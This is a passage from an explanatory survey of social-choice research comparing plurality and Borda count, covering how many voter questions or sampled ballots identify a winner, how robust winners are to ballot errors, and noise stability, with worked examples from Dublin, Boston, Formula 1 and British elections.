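| Dublin, comparing two candidates | 18.6 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 33 |
| Dublin, naming the next-best | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 11 |

For next-best questions, the method designed to gain the most new information is the same as asking everyone in rounds. Choosing voters more carefully saves about a fifth of those questions. The savings are larger for comparisons, where the strategy also involves choosing which two candidates to ask about.

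Finding an approximate answer takes far fewer questions. In the Dublin data, the strategy needed about six comparisons per voter to reduce the maximum regret to 18% of its initial value, while the other two methods needed 24 to 26. In Mallows profiles with 100 voters and 20 candidates, the strategy needed more questions as the voters' rankings became less alike. Under impartial culture, it needed nearly complete rankings.

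To measure how much room for improvement remains, Shah and Yu compared the number of questions that level pruning needed on more than 7,000 real preference profiles with the smallest number possible in hindsight. The median ratio was typically close to 2 and did not clearly rise with the number of candidates. Pruning saved noticeably more questions for Borda than for the other rules they tested, and it saved none for plurality.

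A close election can still require asking almost every question. In Shah and Yu's worst case, two thirds of the voters rank three candidates A-B-C and one third rank them B-C-A, so A and B tie. If one voter's second and third choices are swapped, A wins. That voter may be the last one asked, so the procedure can have to ask every voter for a first and second choice, although about a third as many answers would have been enough in hindsight.

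Asking one voter at a time also makes voters wait for one another, because each question depends on the previous answers. Kalech and colleagues proposed another version, in which voters rank several candidates in each of a fixed number of rounds. It interrupts voters less often, but it can end before the winner is certain, and it gives no limit on how far the chosen candidate might fall short.

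## Estimating the winner from pairwise comparisons or a sample of voters

In some surveys, people choose between two candidates at a time instead of ranking them all. Other surveys collect full ballots from only a small part of the electorate. Pairwise choices are enough to estimate the Borda winner, but not always the plurality winner. A random sample of voters can identify either winner, and which rule needs the larger sample depends on the electorate.

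### What pairwise tallies can settle

Complete pairwise tallies determine every Borda score but can leave the plurality winner open. In the 62-voter election, the ten pairs of opposite ballots, A-D-C-B and B-C-D-A, add ten votes to each side of every head-to-head contest. Any other ten opposite pairs would do the same. If ten of these voters instead had D-A-B-C and the other ten had C-B-A-D, every tally would stay the same, but D would win under plurality with 27 first places to C's 25. If ten had B-A-D-C and ten had C-D-A-B, C would win with 25 to D's 17. The same tallies are consistent with a plurality win by A, C or D, while the Borda winner is D in every case. Nehring notes that earlier results identify Borda as the only scoring rule that depends on majority margins alone.

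First-choice counts have the opposite limitation, since they fix the plurality scores but not the Borda scores.

Comparisons can reveal a voter's first choice if that voter answers enough of them. Each answer rules out one candidate, so finding the favourite among m candidates takes m−1 comparisons, or 19 with 20 candidates. For Borda, a single answer from each voter is useful, because it doesn't matter which answers came from the same person.

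### Estimating Borda scores from random comparisons

Dividing a candidate's Borda score by n(m−1) gives the probability that a random voter prefers that candidate to a random rival. In the 62-voter election, this is 131/186, or 70%, for D, 64% for C, 41% for A and 24% for B. One can estimate this probability by asking random voters to compare random pairs of candidates, then calculating what share of its comparisons each candidate wins. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this share the normalized Borda score.

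The number of comparisons needed per candidate grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of candidates. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) comparisons per candidate are enough to estimate every candidate's probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ that any estimate is further off. For 20 candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 1,337 comparisons per candidate. Asking about each of the 190 pairs 71 times achieves this with 13,490 answers, or about 13 from each of 1,000 voters. According to *Who is in Your Top Three?* (Garg, Gelauff and colleagues, 2019), an algorithm published by Lee and colleagues in 2014 similarly approximates the Borda rule when the number of comparisons per voter is logarithmic in the number of candidates.

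In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah and Wainwright studied the simplest method, which ranks candidates by the number of comparisons they win. They call it Copeland's method, though that name usually refers to counting majority contests won, and they also describe it as a special case of the Borda count. In their model, every pair of candidates has the same number of opportunities to be compared, and each opportunity has the same probability of producing a comparison.

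Suppose each of m candidates takes part in about c comparisons. If the best candidate's probability of beating a random opponent exceeds the second-best's by at least 8√(log m / c), counting wins identifies the best candidate with an error probability of at most 1/m¹⁴. With seven or more candidates, if the lead may be as small as (1/7)√(log m / c), every method has an error probability of at least 1/7 in some cases. Counting wins is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the two thresholds differ by a factor of 56, which corresponds to a factor of about 3,100 in the number of comparisons.

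The guarantee for counting wins requires no assumption about how the results for different pairs are related, so it holds even when majorities form a cycle. Many other methods assume that each candidate has a single underlying strength. Shah and Wainwright found that one of these, the spectral MLE, performed poorly on data that didn't fit its model.

### Why each pair needs equal weight

If some pairs come up more often than others, a candidate's share of wins depends partly on which opponents it happened to face. In the 62-voter election, C beats B by 52 votes to 10. Suppose a survey asks about C and B three times as often as about any other pair. C's share of wins then rises from 119/186, or 64%, to

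(25 + 42 + 3 × 52) / (5 × 62) = 223/310 = 72%.

D's share stays at 70%, so C wrongly appears to be the Borda winner. A larger survey with the same imbalance would not correct this error, but it would make the result look more certain.

The remedy is to calculate the result for each pair separately and then average each candidate's results against all rivals with equal weights, which brings C back to 64%. This works only if every pair has some comparisons, and a pair with very few makes the average unreliable. The voters who answer each question must also be a random sample. If mostly C's supporters answer the questions about C, equal weights won't correct the error.

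Even when every pair is equally likely to come up, some pairs come up more often than others by chance, which makes the estimate less precise. In a large electorate with the same proportions as the 62-voter election, counting wins puts D ahead of C with 95% probability after about 1,740 comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, or after about 720 if the survey asks about every pair equally often.

The same problem arises when developers train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that with unlimited data and equally likely pairs, the standard method of learning a single score for each response ranks responses by Borda count, even when people's preferences differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that for a related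 training method, the ranking depends on how often each response appears. In one example, raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

### How many voters to sample

With a random sample of complete ballots, the question is how many it takes to put two candidates in the right order. Let d be x's points minus y's on one ballot, and let g and v be the mean and variance of d across the electorate. In a sample of N ballots, the average of d has a standard deviation of √(v/N). For a 95% chance that x comes out ahead, g has to be about 1.645 times that, so

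N ≈ 2.7 × v / g².

Halving the lead therefore quadruples the sample. The size of the electorate doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample.

Under plurality, d is 1, 0 or −1, and v equals the two candidates' combined share of first places minus g². Under Borda, d is the number of places between them, negative when y is higher. With the proportions of the 62-voter election, plurality needs about 690 ballots to put A ahead of D, because A has only 3 more first places than D among the 62 ballots. Borda needs about 70 to put D ahead of C, because D is one place above C on 37 ballots and one place below on 25.

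Borda sometimes needs more sampled ballots than plurality to identify its winner. If three voters rank A-B-C for every two who rank B-C-A, plurality needs about 65 ballots to put A ahead of B, while Borda needs about 146 to put B ahead of A. The average lead is 0.2 points per ballot under both rules, but it varies more from ballot to ballot under Borda.

Garg and colleagues derived the exact rate at which such errors disappear. The chance of putting two candidates in the wrong order is at most e^(−rN), where r depends on the rule and the electorate. For plurality, if the two candidates have shares f and h of the first places,

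r = −ln(1 − (√f − √h)²).

In the 62-voter example, r is about 0.0020 for A and D under plurality and 0.019 for D and C under Borda, so identifying the winner is almost ten times as fast under Borda.

The same paper tested this on a 2016 vote in Boston on how to spend part of the city's budget, by repeatedly drawing random samples of the ballots. All the rules compared, including plurality and Borda, chose the same project when applied to all the ballots. In samples of 400 ballots, counting only first choices failed to select that project 20% of the time, while counting each voter's top two or top three failed only 0.1% of the time. Voters often ranked the winner second or third, while the runner-up was often outside their top three.

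General guarantees have to cover every electorate with a given margin. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, measure the margin by the smallest number of ballots one would have to change to get a different winner. If this is at least εn, the sample needed to find the winner with error probability δ is proportional to

- log(1/δ)/ε² for plurality
- at most log(m/δ)/ε² for Borda.

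The plurality bound is optimal up to a constant factor. For Borda, any method needs a sample size at least proportional to (1−δ) log(m)/ε², so the Borda bound is also optimal up to a constant factor when δ is fixed.

The number of candidates matters for Borda because many can have almost the same score as the winner, and a sampling error in any of their scores could change the result. Under plurality, the candidates share a fixed number of first places, so only a few can have large shares. To prove the lower bound for Borda, Bhattacharyya and Dey construct m electorates with almost uniformly random rankings. In each one, a different candidate is in the top half of slightly more ballots than any other candidate. Identifying the winner means working out which electorate the sample came from, and each ballot gives very little information about that.

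*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) shows that, with m candidates, a sample of 9/(2ε²) × ln(2/δ) ballots is enough for plurality and 9/(2ε²) × ln(2m/δ) is enough for Borda. With ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 6,640 ballots for plurality, and for Borda about 9,140 with four candidates or 12,030 with 20. These sizes allow for the least favourable electorate, so an ordinary one may need far fewer.

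### When part of the electorate stays at home

Turnout can also be seen as a sampling problem, though the people who vote may not be a random sample. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2018), in *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes*, calculated how often three-candidate elections choose the Condorcet winner of the whole electorate when only some people vote. The figures below are for very large electorates in which such a candidate exists:

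| Turnout | Plurality, impartial culture | Borda, impartial culture | Plurality, impartial anonymous culture | Borda, impartial anonymous culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 49% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| 40% | 56% | 61% | 55% | 56% |
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| 80% | 69% | 78% | 85% | 87% |
| 100% | 76% | 90% | 88% | 91% |

Borda does better at every turnout above zero. Under impartial culture, plurality gets halfway from 33% to its full-turnout figure at about 35% turnout, and Borda at about 42%, but Borda's full-turnout figure is higher. Gehrlein and Lepelley's formula implies that Borda performs exactly as well as plurality does at a turnout one third higher, so Borda with 75% of the electorate voting matches plurality with everyone voting.

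Borda never elects the Condorcet loser among the people who vote, but it can elect the Condorcet loser of the whole electorate when some people don't vote. Under impartial culture with 40% turnout, Borda does this in 11% of cases and plurality in 14%. At 80% turnout, the figures are 3% and 7%.

Gehrlein and Lepelley find these results alarming, since turnout in the 2014 US elections was only 36.7%. The impartial culture figures don't justify that much concern. In this model, each person decides at random whether to vote, and the missing ballots matter only because the candidates are almost tied. In the three-candidate Mallows example described earlier, with φ = 0.5, 100 random ballots are enough for both rules to elect the favourite more than 99% of the time. In a large electorate of that kind, random abstention would almost never change the winner.

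Leads are usually larger under impartial anonymous culture, but this model also allows for a more realistic danger, that supporters of one candidate are much more likely to stay at home than supporters of another. At 40% turnout, both rules do slightly worse than under impartial culture, and neither can correct for a group of voters who don't turn up.

### Votes as noisy reports of a true ranking

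Votes are sometimes estimates of a fact, as when people online rank pictures by how many dots they contain. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) asked how many such votes a rule needs to recover the complete true order. They assumed that votes follow a Mallows model centred on that order.

The number of votes plurality needs to rank the candidates correctly grows exponentially with the number of candidates. The candidate in true position i comes first on a share of ballots proportional to φ^(i−1), so the weakest candidates almost never come first. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, the ninth-best is first on about one ballot in 510 and the tenth on one in 1,020. By the sample-size formula above, plurality needs about 8,300 votes to order these two correctly with 95% probability, and each additional candidate doubles that number. Borda needs only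 about 34 votes because it uses both candidates' positions on every ballot.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that Borda can recover the whole ranking from a number of votes proportional to m² log m. The proof uses the fact that neighbouring candidates differ by at least (1−φ)/2 points per ballot on average. It allows for swings of up to m points on a ballot, which are rare in a Mallows model, so the true requirement is probably lower. The best possible method, the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes, needs a number of votes proportional only to log m.

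Ballots on which voters approve a fixed number of candidates have the same weakness as plurality. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, proved that such ballots require exponentially many voters, whatever the fixed number is. They also proved that asking each voter to approve a random number of candidates reduces the number of voters needed to a polynomial in m.

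Recovering the whole order is a harsh test for plurality, which is meant to find only a winner. Caragiannis and colleagues cite work by Flavio Chierichetti and Jon Kleinberg suggesting that plurality is close to optimal for finding a single correct answer. The sample-size formula allows a direct comparison in the Mallows model. With very many candidates, the number of votes needed to put the best candidate ahead of the second-best with 95% probability is about

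- 2.7 × [(1+φ)/(1−φ)³ − 1] for plurality
- 2.7 × [(1+φ)³/(1−φ)² − 1] for Borda.

| φ | Plurality | Borda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 30 | 34 |
| 0.7 | 168 | 145 |
| 0.8 | 606 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 5,140 | 1,850 |

Plurality needs fewer votes than Borda when φ is below about 0.62, and more when it is above. Lower places add more noise than information when voters are usually right about the best candidate, but a good candidate's second and third places become valuable evidence when voters are often wrong.

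Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared ballots on which voters approve a fixed number of candidates. Asking for one favourite identifies the best candidate fastest up to a φ of about 0.5, but asking for about half the candidates works better when votes are very noisy. The real elections they studied most resembled Mallows models with φ between 0.8 and 0.9, a range that favours Borda, although they stress that real votes don't follow such a model.

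With unlimited votes, plurality and Borda count both recover the true order in this setting. Caragiannis and colleagues prove this for every scoring rule if rankings become less likely the more adjacent swaps separate them from the truth, even if the probabilities don't follow the Mallows formula. This condition may still fail in practice, and they cite experiments by Andrew Mao and colleagues in which people's errors were far from the Mallows pattern.

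## Testing a winner against small changes in the votes

Even complete ballots can misstate what voters want. People fill them in hurriedly, machines misread them, and some voters change their minds soon afterwards. Four tests measure how much error of this kind a winner could withstand. From cheapest to most expensive, they are the score gap, the smallest number of ballots that must change, the smallest number of adjacent swaps, and simulated random noise. In the 62-voter election, the first three give these results:

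| Test | Plurality: A ahead of D | Borda: D ahead of C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score gap | 3 | 12 |
| Fewest changed ballots that elect someone else | 2 | 4 |
| Fewest adjacent swaps that elect someone else | 2 | 7 |

### The score gap

The score gap is the winner's score minus the runner-up's, so calculating it requires only the final totals. The size of a Borda lead depends on the points scale, so D's win by 12 Borda points isn't necessarily four times as safe as A's win by 3 first-place votes. If a ballot gave 30, 20, 10 and 0 points instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, D's lead would be 120 with the same votes.

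The two rules also differ in how much one ballot can change the winner's lead. Under plurality, a voter who switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by 2 votes. Under Borda with m candidates, a voter who moves the winner from first place to last and the runner-up from last to first reduces it by 2(m−1) points, which is 6 with four candidates and 18 with ten. A 12-point lead is therefore less secure in a Borda election with many candidates than in one with few.

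Dividing the gap by these maximum changes still doesn't make the rules comparable. The result would be 1.5 ballots for A and 2 for D, but changing three ballots can't make D lose outright. Few ballots allow the maximum change, and the totals don't show how many do.

### The fewest ballots that must change

The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that must change to produce a different winner. Under plurality, it is the smallest whole number greater than half the score gap. In the 62-voter election, A still leads D by 19 to 18 after one of A's supporters switches to D, but a second switch puts D ahead by 19 to 18.

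Under Borda, the most damaging replacement ballot puts the runner-up first and the winner last. If the original ballot had the winner d places above the runner-up, the replacement reduces the winner's lead by d + m − 1. D is one place above C on 37 ballots and never more than one place above, so each replacement reduces D's lead by at most 1 + 3 = 4 points. Three replacements produce a tie, and a fourth elects C.

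Some papers, including Xia's *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (2012), count a tie as a change of outcome. Under that definition, D's margin is 3 instead of 4. A's margin is 2 either way, because the gap is odd and each switch closes it by 2, so it can't end in a tie.

Xia proved that the margin is easy to compute for every scoring rule. For Borda, one takes each rival in turn and replaces ballots in decreasing order of d. The margin is much harder to compute for instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Even deciding whether changing one ballot could alter an instant runoff result is NP-complete.

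The main use of the margin is in auditing elections. Officials compare a random selection of electronic votes with their paper copies, and the larger the margin, the fewer they need to check. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) shows that we can estimate the margin from a sample when no one has the full set of ballots.

Xia also showed that when voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution and every ranking is possible, the margin is almost always proportional either to the number of voters, n, or to its square root. For plurality and Borda, it is proportional to n if one candidate has the highest expected score, and to the square root of n if several share it. The square root applies under impartial culture, where all rankings are equally likely. With three candidates and a million voters, the plurality winner's margin then averages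 only about 240 ballots.

### The fewest adjacent swaps

A changed ballot can mean anything from a slip between two similar candidates to a complete reversal of the ranking. In *On Elections with Robust Winners* (2013), Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind therefore count swaps of adjacent candidates rather than changed ballots, reasoning that a voter may well make such a swap by mistake but is unlikely to put a favourite last.

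In the 62-voter election, all 20 of A's supporters rank D second. Swapping A and D on two of these ballots elects D under plurality. Under Borda, swapping D and C on a ballot that ranks D directly above C takes one point from D and gives C one. Six such swaps tie C and D, and a seventh elects C.

Shiryaev and colleagues give a simple way to find the minimum number of swaps for Borda. Swapping the winner with the rival reduces the winner's lead by 2, while moving the winner down past another candidate, or the rival up past one, reduces it by 1. The method therefore starts with the ballots where the winner is closest above the rival and moves the winner down until it has passed the rival. A needs 34 swaps to overtake D under Borda. Ten of them are on the B-C-D-A ballots, where A is directly below D, and the rest are on ballots where another candidate is between the two.

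The same researchers calculated how safe a winner can be. A very safe Borda winner is first on every ballot, while half the voters rank the other candidates in one order and half in the opposite order. With ten candidates and 100 voters, it takes at least 410 swaps to produce a tie with this winner. Under plurality, with the same numbers of candidates and voters, 88 well-chosen swaps are always enough to end the winner's sole lead. As the number of candidates, m, grows, the largest number of swaps that can be needed under Borda approaches m/2 times the largest number under plurality. This comparison covers only the safest elections each rule allows, so it is weak evidence of how safe an ordinary winner is.

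Counting swaps requires more information than the other two tests do. Under plurality, first choices are enough to find the score gap and the margin of victory. They don't show how many swaps it would take to elect D, because that depends on where A's supporters rank D.

### Two elections with the same plurality margin

Both minimum counts assume that errors strike where they do most harm. Random errors affect all ballots, and some of them help the winner. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, illustrate the difference with two elections of 99 voters, in which other candidates fill the remaining places:

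| Election | 50 voters | 49 voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | A first, B second | B first, A last |
| E′ | A first, B last | B first, A second |

A wins both elections under plurality by 50 votes to 49, with a margin of victory of one ballot. In E, B wins if one of A's supporters swaps their top two candidates. Boehmer and colleagues say that in E′, B can win only if one of A's supporters moves B from last place to first. That is slightly too strong, since B also wins if two of A's supporters each put a third candidate first. The smallest number of swaps that makes B win is therefore one in E and two in E′, which suggests that the elections are almost equally close.

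Random errors show a much clearer difference between E and E′. Suppose each voter independently has a 10% chance of swapping their top two candidates. In E, an error by one of A's supporters moves a vote from A to B, while an error by one of B's supporters only takes a vote from B. In E′, A gains from errors by B's supporters. A remains the sole winner about 17% of the time in E and about 87% of the time in E′.

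### Simulated noise and the 50%-winner threshold

To measure how robust a winner is to small changes in the votes, Boehmer and colleagues replace each ballot with a random draw from a Mallows model centred on that ballot. Because each ballot has its own centre, the method doesn't assume that the voters share a true ranking.

The effect of the spread parameter φ depends on the number of candidates, so the method uses a rescaled noise level. This is the expected number of swaps divided by the number expected if every ballot became completely random. With m candidates, a completely random ballot has an expected m(m−1)/4 swaps. At level 0 nothing changes, and at level 1 the original ballots have no influence. With ten candidates and 100 voters, level 0.2 means an average of 4.5 swaps per ballot, or 450 in total.

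The simulation then takes four steps:

1. Choose a noise level and replace every ballot with a random draw.
2. Count the new ballots and record who wins.
3. Repeat this 500 times to estimate the original winner's chance of winning.
4. Do the same at higher noise levels until that chance is below one half.

The 50%-winner threshold is the level of random noise in the votes at which the original winner's chance of winning falls to 50%. A low threshold means that a small amount of noise is enough to make the winner's defeat more likely than not. Thresholds of 25% and 75% correlate strongly with the 50% threshold, so they lead to much the same comparisons. Simulation is necessary because exact winning probabilities are computationally hard to find under both plurality and Borda.

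With this noise in the 62-voter election, a ballot's original first, second, third and fourth choices come first with probabilities proportional to 1, φ, φ² and φ³. A's expected number of first places is therefore proportional to 20 + 17φ² + 25φ³, and D's to 17 + 35φ + 10φ². The two are equal when φ is about 0.088, or a noise level of 0.09, which means about 17 random swaps among the 62 ballots. At that level, A's chance of winning outright under plurality is already below one half, while D still wins under Borda about 98% of the time. D's expected Borda score remains the highest at every noise level below 1.

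### Plurality and Borda in artificial elections

Boehmer and colleagues compared five rules in artificial elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. They generated 500 elections for each of 16 settings, which ranged from identical ballots to impartial culture. The rules were plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Copeland's rule and Bucklin's rule. Copeland's rule scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses. Bucklin's rule counts first choices, then adds second choices, then third choices, and so on until a candidate has been ranked by a majority of voters.

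Copeland and Borda winners were the most robust, followed by Bucklin, instant runoff and plurality. This order held however much the voters agreed. All the rules became less robust as the ballots became more varied, but some declined more than others. Under impartial culture, the average threshold was about 0.2 for plurality and instant runoff and about 0.4 for the other three. A typical Borda winner therefore withstood about 900 random swaps before its chance of winning fell below one half, compared with about 450 for a typical plurality winner. Both figures are approximate because the simulations tested noise levels only in steps of 0.1.

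Borda's advantage over plurality in robustness is largest under impartial culture. Chance decides the winner in those elections, so a higher threshold doesn't make the Borda winner a better choice. The comparison is more useful when voters partly agree, and Borda winners were also more robust in those elections.

An earlier study by the same four researchers, *On the Robustness of Winners* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020), appeared in 2021 as *Winner Robustness via Swap- and Shift-Bribery*. It used a more varied collection of 800 artificial elections, again with 10 candidates and 100 voters. Some came from impartial culture, Mallows models or urn models, and others from spatial models, in which voters and candidates have positions in a space and voters prefer nearby candidates.

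They made a fixed number of random swaps instead of drawing from a Mallows model, and expressed that number as a share of the 4,500 swaps possible in an election of this size. Completely random ballots differ from the originals by half of all possible swaps on average, so a share of 0.5 corresponds to about level 1 on the later scale. The two methods order elections almost identically, with correlations of 0.98 or more for all five rules.

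Borda winners were usually more robust here as well. By far the most common Borda threshold was 0.45, so the original winner remained more likely than not to win until the ballots were almost random. Plurality thresholds were spread much more evenly, with small peaks at 0.1 and 0.45. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that plurality winners are less robust because a losing candidate with many second places can quickly gain first places, and because the winner has the most first places to lose.

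The score gap predicted these thresholds poorly. Plurality winners with a lead of 10 votes had thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. In one election, a winner who led by only 3 votes stayed ahead until 35% of all possible swaps had been made. In another, the candidate in seventh place became the most likely winner after about 10% of possible swaps. That candidate had a much higher Borda score than anyone else, so a few swaps were often enough to reach first place. Very large gaps were more informative, since every plurality winner with a lead above 25 votes had a threshold above 0.2.

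Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) provide separate support for Borda in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. They were helping a Pittsburgh charity decide where to send donated food, using a computer model to predict how the people involved would rank the possible recipients. To represent prediction errors, they also replaced each ranking with a random one drawn from a Mallows distribution centred on it. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the chance that noise reversed two options in the Borda order fell quickly as the difference between their scores grew. This was true both when voters mostly agreed and when they came from two opposed groups.

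Kahng and colleagues' results are less favourable to Copeland, despite its high average robustness in the five-rule comparison. Suppose 60 voters rank X first and Y second, while 40 rank Y first and X last. X beats Y by 60 votes to 40. Now suppose noise swaps X and Y on 12 of the 60 ballots, where they are adjacent, but on none of the 40, where they are far apart. Y then wins by 52 to 48. Kahng and colleagues use profiles of this type to prove that noise can overturn large head-to-head majorities, and therefore the order under Copeland and many related rules. Borda puts Y ahead both before and after the noise.

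### When the electorate splits into opposed camps

Borda's advantage doesn't extend to every electorate. In further simulations, Boehmer and colleagues reversed each generated ballot with a probability of 30% or 50%. At 50%, the electorate consists of two camps of about equal size with opposite views. Winners became less robust under all the rules, but when the members of each camp agreed closely, Borda, Copeland and Bucklin winners lost the most robustness. When both camps were perfectly united, winners under these three rules were slightly less robust than under impartial culture.

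An example shows why Borda winners are vulnerable here. Suppose 54 voters rank ten candidates from 1 to 10, and the other 46 rank them from 10 to 1. Candidate 1 wins under both rules. Under plurality, the only other candidate with first-place votes is candidate 10, whom candidate 1's supporters rank last. Noise would have to make nine adjacent swaps on one of their ballots to turn it into a vote for candidate 10. Under Borda, candidate 1 has 486 points, candidate 2 has 478, and scores keep falling in steps of 8 to 414 for candidate 10. Candidate 1 leads candidate 2 by only 8 points, and a single swap on any of the 54 ballots that rank them first and second would put candidate 2 ahead on that ballot.

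Boehmer and colleagues think this fragility is appropriate. The winner depends only on which camp is slightly larger, so in their view the result shouldn't look secure. On this reading, the lower robustness of Borda, Copeland and Bucklin is an advantage.

The argument is persuasive if the sizes of the camps are uncertain, for example because turnout varies. It is weaker if 54 voters firmly support one side, since adjacent swaps don't represent doubt about which camp is larger. It also matters who would replace the winner. In the example, a few swaps under Borda would probably elect candidate 2, the larger camp's second choice, so most of the majority would lose little.

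### Ballots that list only some candidates

Short ballots can make a plurality winner so fragile that any swap of candidates on the ballots defeats it. In an example by Boehmer and colleagues, x voters list only C, while x + 1 voters rank D first and C second. With x = 10, D wins by 11 votes to 10. The only possible swap is between D and C on one of the 11 longer ballots, which makes C the winner by 11 to 10. Further swaps only increase C's lead.

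This extreme result depends on the simulation never adding a candidate whom a voter left out, which means the ten voters who listed only C can't make a mistake in D's favour. Boehmer and colleagues chose this approach to avoid guessing where unlisted candidates belong. It suits elections where some candidates weren't available to some voters. If voters stopped ranking early, it may make D look weaker than it is.

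A winner can also withstand noise because rivals are missing from many ballots. If one candidate is on every ballot and each rival is on only a few, that candidate is likely to win even after noise has randomized the order of every ballot.

### Formula 1 and parliamentary seats

Boehmer and colleagues also applied the simulation to recorded results, beginning with the 38 Formula 1 championships from 1981 to 2018. They treated each race as a voter who ranks the drivers in finishing order. The championship's own points system determined the winner, so these results are not directly about plurality or Borda.

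Many of the champions were surprisingly vulnerable. The average threshold was 0.36, and in eight seasons it was below 0.1. In 2007, the champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. An average of five random swaps across the whole season gave the champion a 22% chance of losing the title. Of the 357 possible single swaps, 20 (5.6%) cost the champion the title. The points system helps explain this, because a single swap among the top three places changed a driver's score by two points, twice the champion's lead.

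In 1994, the final gap was also one point. The champion won eight races, came second in two, and either missed or failed to finish the other six. Of the 12 possible random swaps involving him, ten would have moved him down and given the title to the runner-up. But in 2008, another champion with a one-point lead remained the most likely winner even after many swaps. Across all the seasons, the correlation between the score gap and the threshold was 0.66.

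Random swaps model luck in a race only crudely, because the simulation treats all neighbouring pairs alike. Two drivers who finish a tenth of a second apart could more easily have changed places than two who finish a minute apart. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting swaps by the difference in finishing times.

They found much safer winners in politics, where they treated each constituency as a voter who ranks the parties by their local results. The plurality winner is then the party with the most seats. Among the 2014 council elections of 1,317 Polish towns and cities, those without a tie had an average threshold of 0.78. Most of the British general elections from 1974 to 2019 had thresholds of at least 0.9. These thresholds are higher than in most of the artificial elections, but many constituency rankings contained only a few parties, which can itself make a winner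 look safer.

The British election of February 1974 was an exception. Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297, and the threshold was only 0.07, or about 89 swaps across 635 constituencies. The Conservatives' Borda score was 95 points higher than Labour's. Their strength below first place didn't count under plurality, but it meant that random changes tended to help them. In the election eight months later, Labour led by 42 seats and the threshold was 0.5.

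### Later studies

Researchers have since used similar tests for other kinds of elections. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) applied the 50%-winner threshold to 460 elections in which residents chose which public projects to fund. A clear majority had thresholds above 25%, and the choice of rule made a substantial difference. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) studied committees elected by voters who approve candidates instead of ranking them. Depending on the rule, a small change to the votes either has only a minor effect or can replace the entire committee.

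Neither compares plurality with Borda, so the direct evidence still comes mainly from the two studies by Boehmer, Bredereck, Faliszewski and Niedermeier. Their finding applies specifically to many random swaps in typical artificial elections. *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007) reports the opposite result for a single random swap in the least favourable profile, with plurality far more robust than Borda. Plurality also does better than Copeland under the random vote corruption simulated in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022).

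## Why the more stable rule depends on the kind of error

In the experiments by Boehmer and colleagues, where random errors swapped adjacent candidates, Borda winners usually survived more errors than plurality winners. Other kinds of error lead to different results. The table shows how often the winner changes in large three-candidate elections with random ballots when errors affect 10% of the ballots:

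| Error | Plurality | Borda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random ranking replaces the whole ballot | 21% | 21% |
| Two candidates picked at random trade places | 21% | 21% |
| A random adjacent pair trades places | 18% | 15% |
| The second and third candidates trade places | 0% | 15% |

### Noise stability and its assumptions

The noise stability of a voting rule is the probability that the winner stays the same when random errors corrupt the ballots. In the standard model, every possible ballot is equally likely, and each ballot is then replaced with a new random one with probability ε. *Maximally Stable Gaussian Partitions with Discrete Applications* (Isaksson and Mossel, 2009) describes this as an election in which faulty voting machines register some votes at random. The correlation between the original and final ballots is 1 − ε, so a correlation of 0.99 means the machines replace 1% of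 the ballots.

Some very stable rules are useless. A rule that always elects A never changes its winner. A dictatorship, in which one voter's first choice wins, is also very stable. With three candidates and 1% of ballots replaced, its winner changes only 0.67% of the time, because the dictator's ballot is rarely replaced and the new ballot has the same first choice in a third of cases. The plurality winner changes ten times as often.

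The theorems on noise stability exclude such rules by making two assumptions, which *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2021) explains. All candidates must have the same chance of winning, which rules out always electing A. Each voter must have only a small influence on the result. With two candidates, a voter's influence is the probability that changing their vote would change the winner when everyone else votes at random. A dictator has an influence of 1. In a majority vote among 100 million people, each voter's influence is about 1 in 12,500.

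The theorems also assume impartial culture, where almost every large election is close. This limitation is serious because replacing ballots at random hardly ever changes the winner of a large election with a clear leader. Suppose 620,000 voters have rankings in the same proportions as the 62-voter election, so that A leads D by 30,000 first places. If random ballots replace half of the originals, A's expected lead falls to 15,000, and chance variation is far too small to overturn it.

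### The most stable way to count single votes

For two candidates, Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved in 2005 that, under these assumptions, another rule can be more stable than majority voting only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the largest influence of any voter does. This result is called the Majority is Stablest theorem.

In a large electorate, the majority winner changes with probability arccos(1 − ε)/π, which is 4.5% when ε is 1% and 14.4% when ε is 10%. For small ε, this probability grows with the square root of ε because random errors partly cancel, so four times as many errors only double it. Heilman's survey compares majority voting with a two-tier system of 51 equal states, each casting one vote for its own majority winner. With few errors, the two-tier winner changes about 5.7 times as often as the majority winner.

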